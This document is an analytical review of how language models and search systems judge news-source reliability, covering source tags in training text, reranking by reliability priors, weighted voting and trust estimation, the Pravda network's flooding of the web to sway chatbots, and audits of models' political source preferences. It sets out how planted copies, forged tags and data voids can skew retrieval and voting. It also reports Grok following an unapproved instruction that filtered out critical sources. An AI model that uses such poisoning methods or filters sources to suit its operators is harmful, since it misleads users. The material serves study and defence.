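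They then put new false claims in the tag and asked questions about them. In 9% of its answers, the original model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag. This share rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and to 86% after 10,000. The researchers also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's intermediate calculations. These words appeared when the original model processed a false claim, but the trained model processed false claims much like true ones. It had learned to rely on the tag, despite the false claims in it, because the documents always matched its contents.

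This result might not carry over to news sources, because the tag was in the prompt when the model answered, whereas a newspaper's tag would have appeared only in training. The 9% also understates how often the original model went along with the claims, because its answers usually named their source, which Sutradhar and Roger counted as a failure. Some of the increase therefore comes from the model no longer naming its source, though a news reader would want the source named. The trained model also gave up its false beliefs more easily when challenged than models trained on a single claim did.

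A simple formula shows when agreement is a good substitute for accuracy. Suppose every claim is either true or false, a source is right about a share a of claims, and most other text is right about a share m of them. If the source's errors are independent of everyone else's, it agrees with most other text on this share of claims:

agreement = a × m + (1 − a) × (1 − m) = (1 − m) + a × (2m − 1)

The source gains from being accurate only if m is above one half. The table compares a careful outlet that is right 95% of the time with a careless one that is right 70% of the time.

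| How often most other text is right | Careful outlet agrees | Careless outlet agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 41% | 46% |

A model that rates sources by their agreement with other text will favour a careful outlet over a careless one on subjects where most text is right, and do the reverse where most text is wrong. A website that just repeats the majority view would get the highest rating, with 100% agreement on every subject.

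Judging by Mohri and colleagues' counts of supporting and refuting documents, m is probably high for textbook subjects. Nobody seems to have measured it for contested political claims.

The amount of text from each political side also matters. In Dolma 3, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1. If the two sides disagreed completely about a claim, a left-wing outlet would agree with 64% of the slanted documents and a right-wing outlet with 36%, regardless of which side was correct. The real effect is probably far smaller, because most of the corpus is neutral and a lot of political writing expresses opinions that can't be true or false. But it would still be a partisan bias, even though no rater introduced it, and it would favour the right in a corpus with more right-wing text.

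Developers could counter this by adding checked answers to the training text. Checkers would verify claims from outlets on both sides without knowing which outlet made them, and a program would turn the results into questions and answers like those about xyz. Agreement with verified facts, as well as with popular opinion, would then raise the model's trust in a tag. This could take a lot of work, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained on 5,000 answers per tag, and matching that for a hundred newspapers would require half a million checks. Far fewer might be enough, especially if one check can be used for every outlet that reported the same claim, but nobody appears to have tried this with real outlets.

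### Choosing a label

A developer could begin each document with its web domain, its outlet's score from a company such as NewsGuard, or separate fields for the source, subject and date. These labels differ in how much of the raters' judgement ends up in the model.

| Label | Example | What it carries over from raters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw domain | cnet.com | Nothing |
| Outlet score | 60 out of 100 | Their criteria, mistakes and any partisan bias |
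| Separate fields | cnet.com, technology, 2015 | At most, how they divide up subjects |

Labeling training text with its raw domain involves no ratings, so a rater can't mislead the model, but widely repeated errors still can. The domain also stays the same when an outlet changes owners or reprints another outlet's story, so the label doesn't reflect either.

A real name may also bring in opinions from elsewhere in the corpus. If thousands of posts call a newspaper a rag, the model could connect those posts with the newspaper's tag. The random codes that Gao and colleagues tried would weaken this connection without lowering test scores, although some of it might remain because many articles name their own publisher. But codes are harder to inspect. Rallio (2023), in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, argued for labels in plain words because auditors and users can understand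 them. A developer who used codes could make them easier to inspect by publishing the key.

Any label needs protection against forgery. Even an invented domain in the prompt changes a model's answers, so a dishonest website could begin its pages with a line that imitates a respected newspaper's tag. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi enclosed their labels between two new tokens. If a developer does the same and keeps those tokens out of ordinary text, a website can't copy them.

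Outlet scores reflect the raters' choices, including any bias. If the raters were stricter with right-wing outlets, the training text would repeatedly put low scores before right-wing writing. The model could then extend that bias to outlets that nobody had rated.

Even perfectly fair reliability scores could give a model a political lean. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi put the highest quality score in the prompt of a model trained with such scores, and its average result rose from 46.6% to 47.0%. A developer might do the same with reliability scores to get more accurate answers. But the model would also imitate the high-scoring outlets' wording and choice of stories. If 70 of the 100 best-rated outlets leaned left, its answers would probably lean left too.

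Scores in training text also can't be corrected after the model is trained. A model that had learned Newsmax's old grade from Media Bias Fact Check would keep it until the developer retrained it.

Separate fields for source, date and subject require little work from raters, because the source and date are matters of record. They would let a model distinguish the CDC's vaccine page before November 2025 from the later version. Someone still has to define the subjects, and the definitions can have political consequences. If Fox News is less reliable on politics than on other subjects, it matters whether a story about vaccine mandates counts as politics or health. A program can assign the subject from the text, as Rallio's program did for its labels.

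NewsGuard's 12,765 websites, the 24 topics on the fixed list that Fan, Hashemi and colleagues used, and ten years would give about three million combinations of source, topic and year, many with hardly any text. A model doesn't have to learn each combination separately, since it can apply what it has learned about a source in general. But combining an address with a quality score brought no lasting gain, which suggests that the extra fields won't speed up training. The reason to include them would be to make the model better at judging sources, which those tests didn't measure.

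Adding a subject field can also lead the model to favour the wrong outlet. Suppose nine-tenths of the articles from both the careful and the careless outlet are on subjects where other text is right 90% of the time, and the rest are on a contested subject where it is right 40% of the time. Overall, the careful outlet agrees with other text 82% of the time and the careless one 64%, so a model given only a domain tag would favour the careful outlet on every subject. With a subject field, the model could learn that the careless outlet agrees more often on the contested subject and favour it there. A developer who adds subject fields should therefore use most of the checked answers on contested subjects.

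On balance, a developer should put the source, subject and date in the training text, but not outlet scores. Scores are safer in a search system, where the developer can change them the same day a rater corrects a mistake.

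## Weighing sources when a model searches

Suppose a user asks whether vaccines cause autism. A search system might find fifteen matching passages in its index (a stored copy of many websites) and pass the best five to the model. The reliability of sources can affect which sites the system searches, how it sorts the passages, what information it gives the model about each source, and how it settles disagreements between sources.

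Sources often disagree. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, cite earlier work that found contradictory evidence for 25% of unambiguous open-domain questions. They also gave three recent models conflicting passages on 100 contested questions. About half of the claims in the models' answers agreed with one passage and contradicted another without acknowledging the disagreement, and asking for a balanced answer hardly helped.

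### Choosing which sites to search

The crudest method is to keep a list of sites that the system never searches. It has the same faults as blocking domains before pretraining, except that a developer can quickly reverse it.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, describe a milder alternative. Their system searches sources one at a time, starting with the most reliable, and stops once it has found four with something relevant, so it reaches a poor source only if too few better ones cover the question.

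In a simulation with 1,000 sources, consulting all of them used 627,115 tokens per question and gave 78.0% correct answers. Stopping at four used 5,415 tokens and gave 76.8%. Choosing the four most reliable sources without checking whether they had anything relevant gave only 68.9%, because even reliable sources don't help with subjects they don't cover.

### Multiplying similarity by reliability

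Search systems usually turn the question and each passage into long lists of numbers, and calculate a similarity that is close to 1 when the two have nearly the same meaning. This number has nothing to do with who wrote the passage. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply it by the source's reliability prior:

score = similarity × reliability prior

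Blogs get a prior of 0.5 and government pages get 0.9. Each page's score is its similarity to the question multiplied by its prior, so a blog post with a similarity of 0.82 scores 0.41 and a government page with a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.63. The government page ranks higher although the blog post matches the question better.

The penalty can outweigh a large difference in relevance. Similarity can't exceed 1, so no blog post can score above 0.5, and a government page with a similarity of 0.56 ranks above every blog post in the index. A home inspector's excellent post about damp basements would rank below a government page that mentions damp in passing.

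The researchers chose these priors by judgement, one for each type of source. Established news gets 0.75 and user-written text 0.40. If the three vaccine documents all had a similarity of 0.8, the CDC's current page would score 0.72, the Associated Press story 0.60 and the anonymous post 0.32. The post rightly comes last, but the CDC page comes first even though its wording on this subject has been misleading since November 2025. A prior for each combination of source, subject and date could avoid this mistake.

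Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the formula on 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to be misleading and close to the test questions. For each of ten questions, the system took the 15 most similar documents and kept the best five. Of the 50 documents kept in total, the number that were relevant rose from 24 to 36, but the number that were misleading fell only from 16 to 14. The number of misleading documents fell on four questions, stayed the same on four and rose on two.

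"Relevant" here meant on the right topic, so the improvement doesn't show that the results became more accurate. The small drop in planted documents is more informative. A planted document with a low prior can stay in the top five only if fewer than five of the other 14 candidates outscore it, so there were probably too few good documents close to those questions for reranking to replace the planted ones.

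The researchers call the results exploratory because ten questions are too few for a significance test. They also tried other priors on four of the questions. When the priors for the best and worst types of source were 0.25 apart, the system found one more relevant document out of 20 than it did without priors. When they were 0.65 or 0.89 apart, it found six more. A planted document with a false label such as "peer-reviewed" would escape the penalty, so the system has to identify the source itself instead of relying on the page's own label.

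Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use a weighted average of trust and similarity instead of multiplying them. With equal weights, a government page that barely concerns the question (trust 0.9, similarity 0.2) would score 0.55, and a user's post that answers it (trust 0.4, similarity 0.65) would score 0.525. Multiplying would put the post ahead, 0.26 to 0.18, so it seems safer when the index contains many reliable pages on other subjects.

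### What models do with a source's name

Once the system has selected the five best passages, their scores affect the answer only if the system gives them to the model. Li and Chen put each document's trust score in the prompt and instruct the model to rely more on documents with high scores. Many systems give the model only the source's name, without a score. In *Whose Facts Win*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how models use the name when they have no score.

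The researchers built 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about invented subjects, such as people, buildings and events. The two tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. The sources, also invented, included newspapers, government agencies, named people and social media accounts. Thirteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters chose between the two versions. The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they added the sources. They showed every pair in both orders because models tend to favour an answer based on where it appears.

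All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. In their combined ranking, government came first, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media accounts. Eleven of the models favoured both government and newspapers over either kind of individual. They also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects.

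The researchers then repeated some of the information, setting one table from a government agency against two identical tables from social media, which had been the weakest of the competing sources.

| Social media side | Average shift from repetition | Preferred source |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 33.90 points | Social media |
| One account, same table twice | 30.04 points | Social media |
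| Two accounts named above one table | 6.17 points | Government |

By Bayes' rule, an account adds no evidence by repeating itself, while a second independent account adds some, whatever the page layout. The models instead responded to how often the text appeared and only slightly to how many people vouched for it. A site could exploit this by getting several copies of one article into the search results.

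Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues therefore retrained the smallest Gemma 3 model in their set, which has 4 billion parameters. An unchanged copy answered prompts without repetition, and the retrained model learned to give the same answers when one table appeared twice. Training used only newspapers and named people, while the test used government agencies and social media accounts. The results below also include a prompt that told the model to consider credibility.

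| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for government, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 to 9.55 | 29.6 to 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 to 7.2 | 3.4 to 9.1 |

The repair removed 79.2% of the repetition effect in the first case and 78.3% in the second. In both cases, the remaining effect is smaller than the preference for government sources, so on average repetition no longer reverses the choice.

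A developer may not need to retrain the model, though. The models mostly ignored the second account when both names appeared above a single table. A search system could merge passages that make the same claim in nearly the same words and list all their sources at the top. Schuster and colleagues caution that duplicates are harder to find in real search results than in their tables. They also tested only forced choices without step-by-step reasoning, in English, on models from 2024 and 2025. Today's best models may handle repetition better.

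A model that ignored repetition perfectly would still rank sources in a fixed order, with government first, then newspapers, then individuals. Schuster and colleagues don't recommend that order, and they point out that institutions can be captured. That ranking would give the wrong result for the CDC's vaccine page, and for any country where the government lies more than the press.

### Weighing votes

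Some systems settle conflicts by a rule and don't leave them to the model. The simplest rule is a vote in which each source counts according to its reliability. If two answers start out equally likely and the sources are independent, the correct weight follows from Bayes' rule. A source that is right a share p of the time multiplies the odds by p / (1 − p), and logarithms turn that multiplication into addition:

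weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln 9 = 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets ln 1.5 = 0.405. Five 60% sources have a combined weight of 2.03, so the single 90% source outweighs them, but six have a combined weight of 2.43 and outweigh it.

If the six are independent, that result is right, and the good source's answer has only a 44% chance of being correct. If five of them copied the sixth, the six should count as one source, and the good source's answer has an 86% chance of being correct. A single copy the system fails to recognise can therefore decide the vote, and a website can make copies for almost nothing.

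Copies do even more damage when a question has many possible answers. Independent sources rarely make the same mistake about a date, so their agreement is strong evidence. If there are ten possible wrong answers and mistakes are spread evenly among them, a source with accuracy p multiplies the odds of its answer over any particular alternative by 10p / (1 − p). Taking the natural log of that factor as the source's weight gives 4.50 for the 90% source and 2.71 for each 60% source, so two of the weaker sources outweigh the stronger one. If one of those two copied the other, the system wrongly treats their agreement as strong evidence.

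### Estimating reliability from agreement

The vote needs a value of p for every source, and nobody has rated most of the web. Google researchers found a way to estimate it from the sources themselves. For *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), they used software to extract 2.8 billion simple statements from web pages, such as that Barack Obama's nationality is American. The method starts by assuming that every source is right 80% of the time and then repeats two steps:

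1. Estimate how likely each statement is to be true, from the accuracy of the sources that make it.
2. Re-estimate each source's accuracy as the average probability of its statements.

It also estimates how often the software misread a page, so that a site doesn't lose trust because of the software's mistakes. It scored about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

Dong and colleagues sampled 100 websites that scored above 0.9 for trust and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of the 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how much other pages link to a site. So the method found accurate sites that few people link to, which no list of famous outlets would include. Of 15 popular gossip sites, all were in the bottom half for trust, although 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank.

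The most common reason for rejecting a high scorer was that its facts were trivial. A site about Hindi films can earn points by repeatedly stating that each film is in Hindi. A political website could likewise get a high score from correct birth dates and capitals while publishing invented stories about immigrants. Dong and colleagues also assumed that sources are independent. They mention techniques for detecting copies, but nobody had applied them to billions of pages.

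Hwang and colleagues adapted the idea for language models. Their system puts the same questions to every source, has a model read each source's answer, and takes a vote. It scores each source's reliability as the share of its answers that match the winning ones, then repeats the vote with these scores as weights until the scores stop changing. In simulations with nine sources, this still worked when most of them were wrong 90% of the time, whereas a simple majority vote failed with more than four such sources. The method can only work with that many unreliable sources if they contradict one another.

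They also tried it on real claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had judged, and on posts from an account on X. For one politician the estimated reliability was 0.175, against 0.165 by PolitiFact's verdicts. For another it was 0.539 against 0.606, and for the X account 0.660 against 0.738. These are good estimates, but the system searched Google News, where it could find articles by fact-checkers, so the test partly measured whether it could find a verdict already published. Fact-checkers also pick doubtful claims, so 0.165 is not the share of everything the first politician said that was true.

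In a small example of bad sources agreeing, five outlets answer the same ten questions. Two careful outlets get all ten right. The other three reprint one another's stories and make the same four errors.

In the first vote, every outlet counts equally, so the three copiers outvote the two careful outlets on the four disputed questions. The copiers therefore match the winning answer every time and get a reliability of 100%, while the careful outlets get 60%. With five sources, the formula that Hwang and colleagues use turns a reliability of w into a weight of 5w − 1, so each copier gets a weight of 4 and each careful outlet gets 2. The copiers win the next vote on the disputed questions 12 to 4. Further rounds don't change the result, so the system wrongly keeps rating the copiers above the careful outlets.

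Suppose the developer had checked two of the disputed questions by hand and set the starting weights from those alone. The careful outlets would start at 4 and the copiers at −1, so the careful outlets would win all four disputed questions. The copiers' estimated reliability would then settle at its true value of 60%, and the careful outlets would keep winning by 8 to 6. The same articles can therefore produce either outcome, depending on the starting weights.

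Dong and colleagues saw a benefit of this kind on real data. When they took starting values from Freebase, a large database of facts, the error in their main model's estimates fell by about half, though Freebase also supplied many of the answers they scored the model against. Li and Chen spread users' feedback through a network of documents. Two documents that come from the same source or support each other get similar scores, while the scores of two that contradict each other should add up to 1. If users mark one newspaper article as reliable, the scores of the newspaper's other articles rise, and the score of any article that contradicts them falls.

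That saves a lot of checking, but on a political question a thumbs-up may only mean that the answer suited the user. If most of a product's users lean one way, their feedback will raise the trust given to that side's outlets, and the network will extend that trust to articles nobody has rated. It would be safer to start from claims that a balanced panel has checked.

In *CrEst*, Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025) score each retrieved document by how close its meaning is to that of the others, without estimating how reliable its source is. This raised one small model's accuracy on a set of real search questions from 59.7% to 64.3%, but lowered another's on a harder set from 26.6% to 22.6%. Adila and colleagues warn that the method can favour unreliable documents when they make up more than half of the results, but argue that this rarely happens. It may be rare for ordinary questions, but when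 serious outlets have ignored a rumour, nearly every document that mentions it may come from people who spread it.

All these methods reward agreement, so an outlet that is the first to get something right initially receives a low score. Like source tags in training text, they also favour whichever political side has more outlets in the index.

### Planted text and gaps in coverage

The best-known attempt to exploit this weakness is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites unrelated to the old Soviet newspaper. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. The agency counted over 190 websites, which published about 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more for AI systems to collect than for people to read.

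Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported on NewsGuard's test of whether ten leading chatbots would repeat the network's false claims. NewsGuard asked each chatbot about 15 false stories in three ways: innocently, with a leading question, and as someone trying to produce propaganda. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false story, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither, according to the full report, which the AI Incident Database reposted.

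Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found much lower numbers. In April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running each prompt four times per chatbot in both Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to back a false claim.

They think most of these citations come from data voids, subjects on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing. Five of their prompts came from NewsGuard and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, and all 34 citations appeared in answers to these ten. The other three prompts concerned well-known false claims that the press had already debunked, and apparently none of the 96 answers to those cited Pravda. If the network had corrupted the models generally, they should have cited it there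 too.

Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. These objections are serious, and 33% shouldn't be read as the chance that an ordinary user gets Russian propaganda. Neither should their own 5%, which rests on 13 prompts, each repeated 32 times, so two or three different prompts could have changed it a lot. The rate also varied by chatbot, and Gemini supported a false claim in 13.5% of its answers.

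The two explanations are compatible. Riddle, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, argued that the findings about data voids don't contradict NewsGuard's. Lawfare attributes some failures to stories that had spread widely across the web, and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. Someone who publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps, and can create new ones by inventing events that no honest reporter had reason to cover.

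Later studies found higher rates than 5%, but on different material. Demos, a British think tank, analysed 3,000 answers from five models in 2026, using claims from a Russian foundation under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% rebutted them. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately covers only subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, so its results are close to a worst case. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. Even so, these results are good evidence that newer models hadn't solved the problem by October 2026.

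Ranking by reliability doesn't help in a data void. If the only page on a subject comes from a site with a prior of 0.1, it ranks first despite its low score. It also wins any vote among sources, because no other page contradicts it. But a lone report from a weak source should make an unlikely claim only slightly more probable. The system therefore needs a minimum score as well as a ranking. If no passage reaches the minimum, the model should tell the user that it found the claim only on an unreliable site and couldn't confirm it. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 answers cited Pravda without endorsing the claim. Only one of them explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented the matter as one of conflicting reports.

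The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) proposes that search systems exclude sites run by hostile states, using a regularly updated list. GDI has an interest in this remedy because it has licensed lists of risky sites to advertising companies, but the idea is sound for the Pravda network, whose sites do no reporting that anyone would miss. Extending the list to ordinary outlets that sometimes repeat Russian claims would be harder to justify, because it would bring back all the problems of blocking by domain.

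A list also misses copies of a listed site's stories on other sites. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, found 919 outside websites that linked to the Pravda network's articles between July 2024 and July 2025. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia contributors had used the network's sites as references. Not every link is an endorsement, but when one of these pages repeats a Pravda story, the story enters the search results under a more respectable name, and a system that takes a vote among sources counts the page as an independent one. A system could reduce the damage by following each page's links and giving a repeated claim the reliability of the site where it first appeared.

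### What developers tell their models

AI companies publish little about how their search systems weigh sources. *TildeOpen LLM* is unusually specific about training text. Its developers dropped sites on public and custom blacklists, along with domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Governments impose sanctions for political reasons, so that criterion doesn't measure accuracy, but anyone can look up which outlets it covers. OpenAI responded to the Demos study in more general terms, saying, according to InternetUA, that ChatGPT draws on a wide range of public sources, cites them openly, and filters harmful content.

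OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. Under the 2025 versions, a model should describe the significant views on disputed topics fairly, especially those that reliable sources support, and give most attention to those with the strongest evidence. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should be sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. Both rules are sensible and neutral between parties, but neither document identifies the reliable sources, so the model has to judge reliability from what it learned in training.

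In February 2025 users discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had been given a more direct instruction, which was to ignore all sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI withdrew it and said an employee had added it without approval. An instruction like this selects sources by their conclusions, so even a very accurate newspaper would be ignored on the subject as soon as it reported something unwelcome.

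In early July 2025 xAI told Grok to look for sources representing all parties and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". xAI also told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI deleted the instruction about political incorrectness that day but kept the one about the media. It later apologised and blamed a separate change, live for 16 hours, that had made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

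If xAI's account is right, the instruction about the media didn't cause those posts. It is still a poor rule for weighing sources. Although it treats left-wing and right-wing newspapers alike and mentions only viewpoints, not facts, it doesn't tell Grok to be equally suspicious of posts on X, which Grok also searches. Grok would therefore discount a columnist's opinion for appearing in a newspaper but not the same opinion from an anonymous user. A fairer instruction would have told Grok to discount any source, professional or not, when a claim suits the source's side.

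Published instructions also don't fully show what a model does. That same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering a contested question, although no published instruction told it to. xAI then added an instruction that answers should not stem from Musk's stated beliefs. Asking a model which sources it trusts isn't a dependable check either. Schuster and colleagues also asked their 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the answer was significantly opposed to the choice the same model had made when the two sources disagreed about a fact.

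## Measuring which sources a finished model trusts

After filtering, tagging and ranking sources, a developer still has to find out which ones the finished model trusts. The simplest audit is to ask the model to rate outlets, which covers thousands of them with little effort. But Schuster and colleagues found that models don't always favour the sources they rate as more credible, so developers also need to give the model the same text under different outlets' names and record how its choices change. This measures its source preference, the tendency to favour the same content more when it comes from one source than from another.

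### Asking a model for ratings

Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the domain names of 7,523 news websites. The models had to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if they didn't know it. On the 3,077 sites that all nine rated, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.79, but the models' average correlation with the expert scores that Lin and colleagues had combined was 0.50.

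The models probably agree so well because they learned from much of the same text. A developer who asked three chatbots instead of one would therefore get little extra evidence.

Larger models more often declined to rate sites, especially unpopular ones, while smaller models made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. An audit should treat a refusal as better than a guess, because a search system can record an unrated source as unknown.

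Yang and Menczer tested for political bias on 2,683 sites whose lean they could estimate from the registered voters who shared them on Twitter. They subtracted the experts' score for each site from the model's. In seven of the nine models, the difference was significantly higher for left-leaning sites than for right-leaning ones. The abstract attributes a liberal bias to all nine, but GPT-4 and o1-mini showed no significant difference.

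Subtracting the experts' scores from a model's is a fair test of political bias only if both use the scale in the same way. Suppose the experts give left-leaning sites 0.7 on average and right-leaning sites 0.6, and a model scores every site 1.5s − 0.3, where s is the expert score, regardless of politics. The model then gives left-leaning sites 0.75 on average, 0.05 more than the experts do, and right-leaning sites 0.6, the same as the experts. It seems to have a liberal bias, even though it gives the same score to any two sites that the experts rate equally. Comparing only sites with equal expert scores would avoid this problem, but any bias in the expert scores would remain.

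Yang and Menczer also told the models to identify as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican. All nine favoured right-leaning sites in the Republican role, and all but o1-mini favoured left-leaning sites in the Democratic role. In the Independent role, five showed no significant lean and four showed a fairly weak liberal one. Every model's ratings also agreed more closely with the experts' in that role than with no role.

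Averaging a model's Democratic and Republican ratings imitates a balanced panel. The average was usually more accurate than either rating alone, but hardly more accurate than the Independent rating. It can't replace real people, because a simulated Republican only reflects what the model has learned about Republicans. The size of the effect also suggests that if a user mentions voting for one party, a chatbot that remembers this may start to trust that party's newspapers more.

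### Experts, parties and memorised answers

A model that agrees with experts may still disagree with much of the public. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared three open models' ratings of 27 American and 20 German outlets with Media Bias Fact Check's grades and with surveys of people from different political camps. The table gives the rank correlations for the American outlets' credibility.

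| | Media Bias Fact Check | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models (range) | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.36 to 0.44 | −0.05 to 0.14 | −0.24 to −0.01 |
| Media Bias Fact Check | | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

With 27 outlets, a correlation weaker than about 0.38 could easily be chance, so the models' small negative correlations with Republicans' opinions mean little. In the bottom row, Media Bias Fact Check's grades agree well with Democrats' opinions and tend to run opposite to Republicans', so a model that copied the grades would appear to lean Democratic. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that the models' apparent lean may come from following experts in this way. That seems plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the experts applied the same standard to both sides.

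The models may also have memorised the ratings. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b named Media Bias Fact Check or AllSides, another ratings site whose survey the researchers used, in 1.8% of its explanations, and it could have used them in others without naming them. Comparing a model with ratings from its own training text partly tests its memory, so there is good reason to check it against newly verified claims.

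In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) looked for the cues behind such ratings. They gave three models the text of 2,302 news homepages and asked whether each site was reliable, then repeated the test with only the web address. The page text added little to what the models already associated with the name. Without it, Gemini 1.5 Flash's agreement with NewsGuard fell from 0.85 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed and false detections.

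The models also listed words from each page that had supposedly determined their verdicts. These included "local news" for reliable sites and "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state" for unreliable ones. One model's five most common words for unreliable sites also included "conservative", which describes political leaning rather than accuracy. A model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, but the errors were consistent with these lists: among outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable, all three models rejected right-leaning ones much more often than the rest. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), a later version with six models, similarly suggests that models may rely on associations between words where a human rater would apply criteria.

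Models' ratings of outlets can show political biases other than American liberalism. Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, had nine models rate the country's 20 most popular outlets. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.72 with one another and 0.45 with those of journalism experts. Most of the models favoured the side of the Awami League, which the researchers class as left-leaning. But the Awami League also governed Bangladesh until August 2024, so the models may have learned to trust outlets close to the government, whatever its politics. An audit in a country where the right had governed for as long could help to show whether models favour the left or the government.

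### Swapping the labels

For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), Khan, Amani and colleagues showed 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong, largely shared preferences, while the smallest had weak ones. For many models, these choices implied a different ranking of outlets from the one they gave when asked directly.

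The researchers then used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, which collects coverage of each event from the left, centre and right. For each event, the model saw one article from each group, chose one and explained why. The researchers varied the order of the articles and tested six conditions. In three of them, the labels were correct, hidden, or correct with an instruction not to favour any source. In the other three, the researchers swapped the labels of two political groups, such as left and right.

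Swapping the source labels on articles separates a model's preference for the source from its preference for the content. The invented example below uses only two articles per event and shows how often three models choose the one from the left-leaning outlet.

| Labels | Prefers the content | Prefers the source | Prefers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Hidden | 70% | 50% | 55% |
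| Swapped | 70% | 30% | 40% |

With correct labels, the three models' choices look the same. When the labels are swapped, the first model keeps choosing the same articles, while the second switches to the articles that now carry the left-leaning outlet's name. The third chooses the left-leaning outlet's articles 70% of the time with correct labels and 40% of the time with swapped labels. The average is 55%, so the content adds 5 percentage points to an even split. The label's effect is half the difference between the two rates, or 15 points.

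Most of the larger models that Khan and colleagues tested resembled the third. They favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and selected right-leaning articles when these appeared under those outlets' names. They also showed some tendency to pass over right-leaning articles, and correct labels made it stronger. Smaller models from the same companies chose more evenly.

Telling the models not to be biased did little, and sometimes increased their preference for left and centre sources. The instruction may fail because it doesn't define bias. A model that has learned to rate the BBC as more accurate than a rival could follow the instruction and still choose the BBC every time.

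Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, got similar results with citations. They gave five models 1,340 questions, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article on the same event, and counted which article the answer cited. The strongest preference, in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, corresponds to about 55 left-leaning citations for every 45 right-leaning ones. Controlled experiments traced the preference to the outlets' names. The models could identify an outlet's politics from its name almost perfectly but were poor at identifying an article's politics from its text. Debiasing instructions again made things worse. Both teams took their articles and political labels from AllSides, so any errors in its labels would affect both studies.

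A model's preference for a source also depends on how the source is named. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its X handle, @apfactcheck, and 51% under the address of its X page. The model apparently didn't associate the handle with the organisation. An audit that uses only full names would overstate how much the model trusts the same organisation's posts. Trusting an impostor would be a more dangerous mistake, and an impostor could choose a handle that looks more like the real name than the real handle does.

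Khan and colleagues found other inconsistencies when they replaced names with credentials. Some models preferred outlets with fewer followers, and the models responded differently to an outlet's age than to its founding year, although the two carry the same information.

The cause of the preferences is still unclear. The researchers counted how often outlets appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten pretraining corpora, but the counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News ranked low despite appearing more often than CNN and the BBC, which ranked high. Two models built on the same pretrained Llama model had markedly different preferences after different later training. This suggests that later training affects the preferences, and that developers can change them without repeating pretraining.

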